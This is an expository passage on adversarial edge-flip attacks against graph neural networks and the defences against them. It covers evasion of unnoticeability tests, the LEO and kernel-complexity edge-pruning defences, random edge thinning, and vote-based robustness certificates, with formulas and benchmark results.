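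Many attacks use a statistical test to keep the altered graph similar to the original. Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, found that these tests are easy to evade. They examined four, including the degree test that Nettack and Metattack use, and built an attack to evade each one. The attacker first uses PGD to pick four times as many candidate edges as the budget allows, then selects from them one at a time, always taking the edge that changes the test result least.

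On Cora, this lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% but weakened the attack by at most two points. None of the four tests reached statistical significance until the attacker had changed more than 10% of the edges. At the usual 5% budget, the tests therefore barely limit an attacker who plans for them.

Jo and colleagues propose a measure based on LEO, a graph neural network that learns to score how likely each edge is to come from an attack. The measure is how often an attack edge gets a more suspicious score than an original one. LEO beat eleven other methods at picking out attack edges in 23 of 28 tests. The team also used it as a defence by removing the most suspicious edges before training. This gave up to 12.4% better accuracy than the best competing method, but it can't restore edges that an attack removed.

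Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, also defend by removing edges, but without training a model to find them. For each pair of nodes, they take the similarity $s_{ij}$ of the two nodes' features after one round of averaging with their neighbours. From these similarities they compute a single number for the graph, the graph kernel complexity:

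$$H_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}\,(\pi - \arccos s_{ij})}{2\pi}, \qquad \mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2}{N}\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y.$$

Here $y$ holds a number for each node's class. The defence doesn't use real labels, so a clustering program supplies the classes. The complexity is low when nodes of the same class have similar features, and it appears in an upper limit on the test error of a simple graph neural network. The score of an edge is the size of the change in complexity when the edge disappears:

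$$\mathrm{KC}(i,j) = \big|\,\mathrm{GKC} - \mathrm{GKC}_{-(i,j)}\big|.$$

The defence removes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores.

For example, suppose two nodes each have class $1$ or $-1$, and their features have a similarity of 0, which gives a complexity of 4. A link then raises the similarity to 0.5. If the nodes belong to different classes, the complexity rises to 6, so the link scores 2. If they belong to the same class, the complexity falls to 3, and the link scores 1. The misleading link has the higher score, so the defence would remove it first.

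However, the score ignores whether the change was up or down. A helpful link that lowered the complexity by 2 would score as high as the misleading one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their observation that attacks tend to add edges with high scores. Their theory doesn't support the pruning rule by itself. They prove that the error after deleting an edge is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{KC}(i,j)} + \epsilon,$$

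where $\epsilon$ is small for large graphs. This limit is higher for edges with higher scores, so it gives the weakest guarantee for exactly those edges that the defence removes.

After a removal-only attack, the graph contains no false edges for the defence to find, but the defence would still remove its fixed share of edges. If some of the edges it removes are influential because they are helpful, the defence would add to the attack's damage. A defence that kept the sign of the change in complexity, and spared edges that lower complexity, would reduce this risk.

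Deleting edges at random can undo an attack that works by adding them. Wu and colleagues trained a GCN on a random third or so of the edges of an attacked Pubmed graph. The GCN's accuracy after Metattack rose from 78.1% to 85.8%, close to the clean 86.2%, but its accuracy after PGD stayed at 81.2%. The results differ because the model trains on the thinned graph but makes its predictions on the full, altered one. Metattack does its damage in training, where most of its added edges are now missing, while PGD's edges cause errors when the model makes predictions. Thinning the graph can't restore deleted edges, but Wu and colleagues didn't test an attack that mostly removes them.

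The closest evidence comes from DICE, where half the flips are removals. On Cora, it lowered GNNGuard's accuracy by 3.0 points and the undefended GCN's by 2.1. That fits the idea that such a defence can't repair removals, but PR-BCD also lowered GNNGuard's accuracy slightly more than the GCN's, so removals may not be the cause of the larger drop.

A defence can also look perfectly robust because it removes too many edges. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, GNNGuard removed every edge from the heterophilic Chameleon graph, and the misclassification rate was zero for every attack because edge flips can't change a prediction that doesn't depend on edges. Results for a defence should therefore include its accuracy on the clean graph. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the clean Cora graph, GNNGuard reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for an ordinary GCN.

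### How certificates count flips

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against a better one. A robustness certificate instead proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. The method in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* proves this by dividing the edges into many groups:

1. Assign each edge to one of $k$ groups. The choice depends only on the features of the edge's two nodes, so flips elsewhere can't affect it.
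2. Train a separate graph neural network on each group.
3. Let the $k$ networks vote on the class of each node.

An added edge lands in one group, and a removed edge disappears from one group. Either way, one flip can change at most one vote, and one changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the prediction can't change as long as the number of flips is at most

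$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The last term breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number. For example, with 500 votes for class 1 and 200 for class 2, any 150 flips leave the prediction unchanged, whether they are additions, removals or a mixture.

More groups allow a stronger guarantee, up to $k/2$ flips, but leave each network with fewer edges. With 800 groups, a network on Cora-ML gets only about ten edges. To make up for this, the method adds edges within each group. A first network predicts the classes, the method links pairs of nodes that this network confidently places in the same class, and a second network trains on the enlarged graph. This restored clean accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most cases. However, adding edges this way relies on homophily and doesn't scale to arXiv.

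An MLP doesn't use edges, so edge flips don't affect its predictions. A robustness certificate against such flips is therefore only useful where its guaranteed accuracy is higher than the MLP's accuracy. Without the added edges, the ensemble on Cora-ML was less accurate than an MLP even on the clean graph.

Counting edge additions and removals equally keeps the proof simple but hides the difference between them. A guarantee against 150 flips has to hold even if all 150 are the most damaging additions. The guarantee is no stronger for a defender who is only worried about removals, because a removal can also change a vote.

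Other certificates set separate limits for additions and removals. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann proposed one in 2020 for attacks on a model that has already been trained. Their method, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes the most common answer. Flipping every pair of nodes in Cora with a probability of 1% would add about 36,600 edges and remove about 54, so the new edges would almost completely obscure the original graph. The method therefore uses one probability for adding edges and another for removing them. The resulting guarantee can allow, for example, no additions and up to ten removals, so it applies directly to an attacker who only removes edges.
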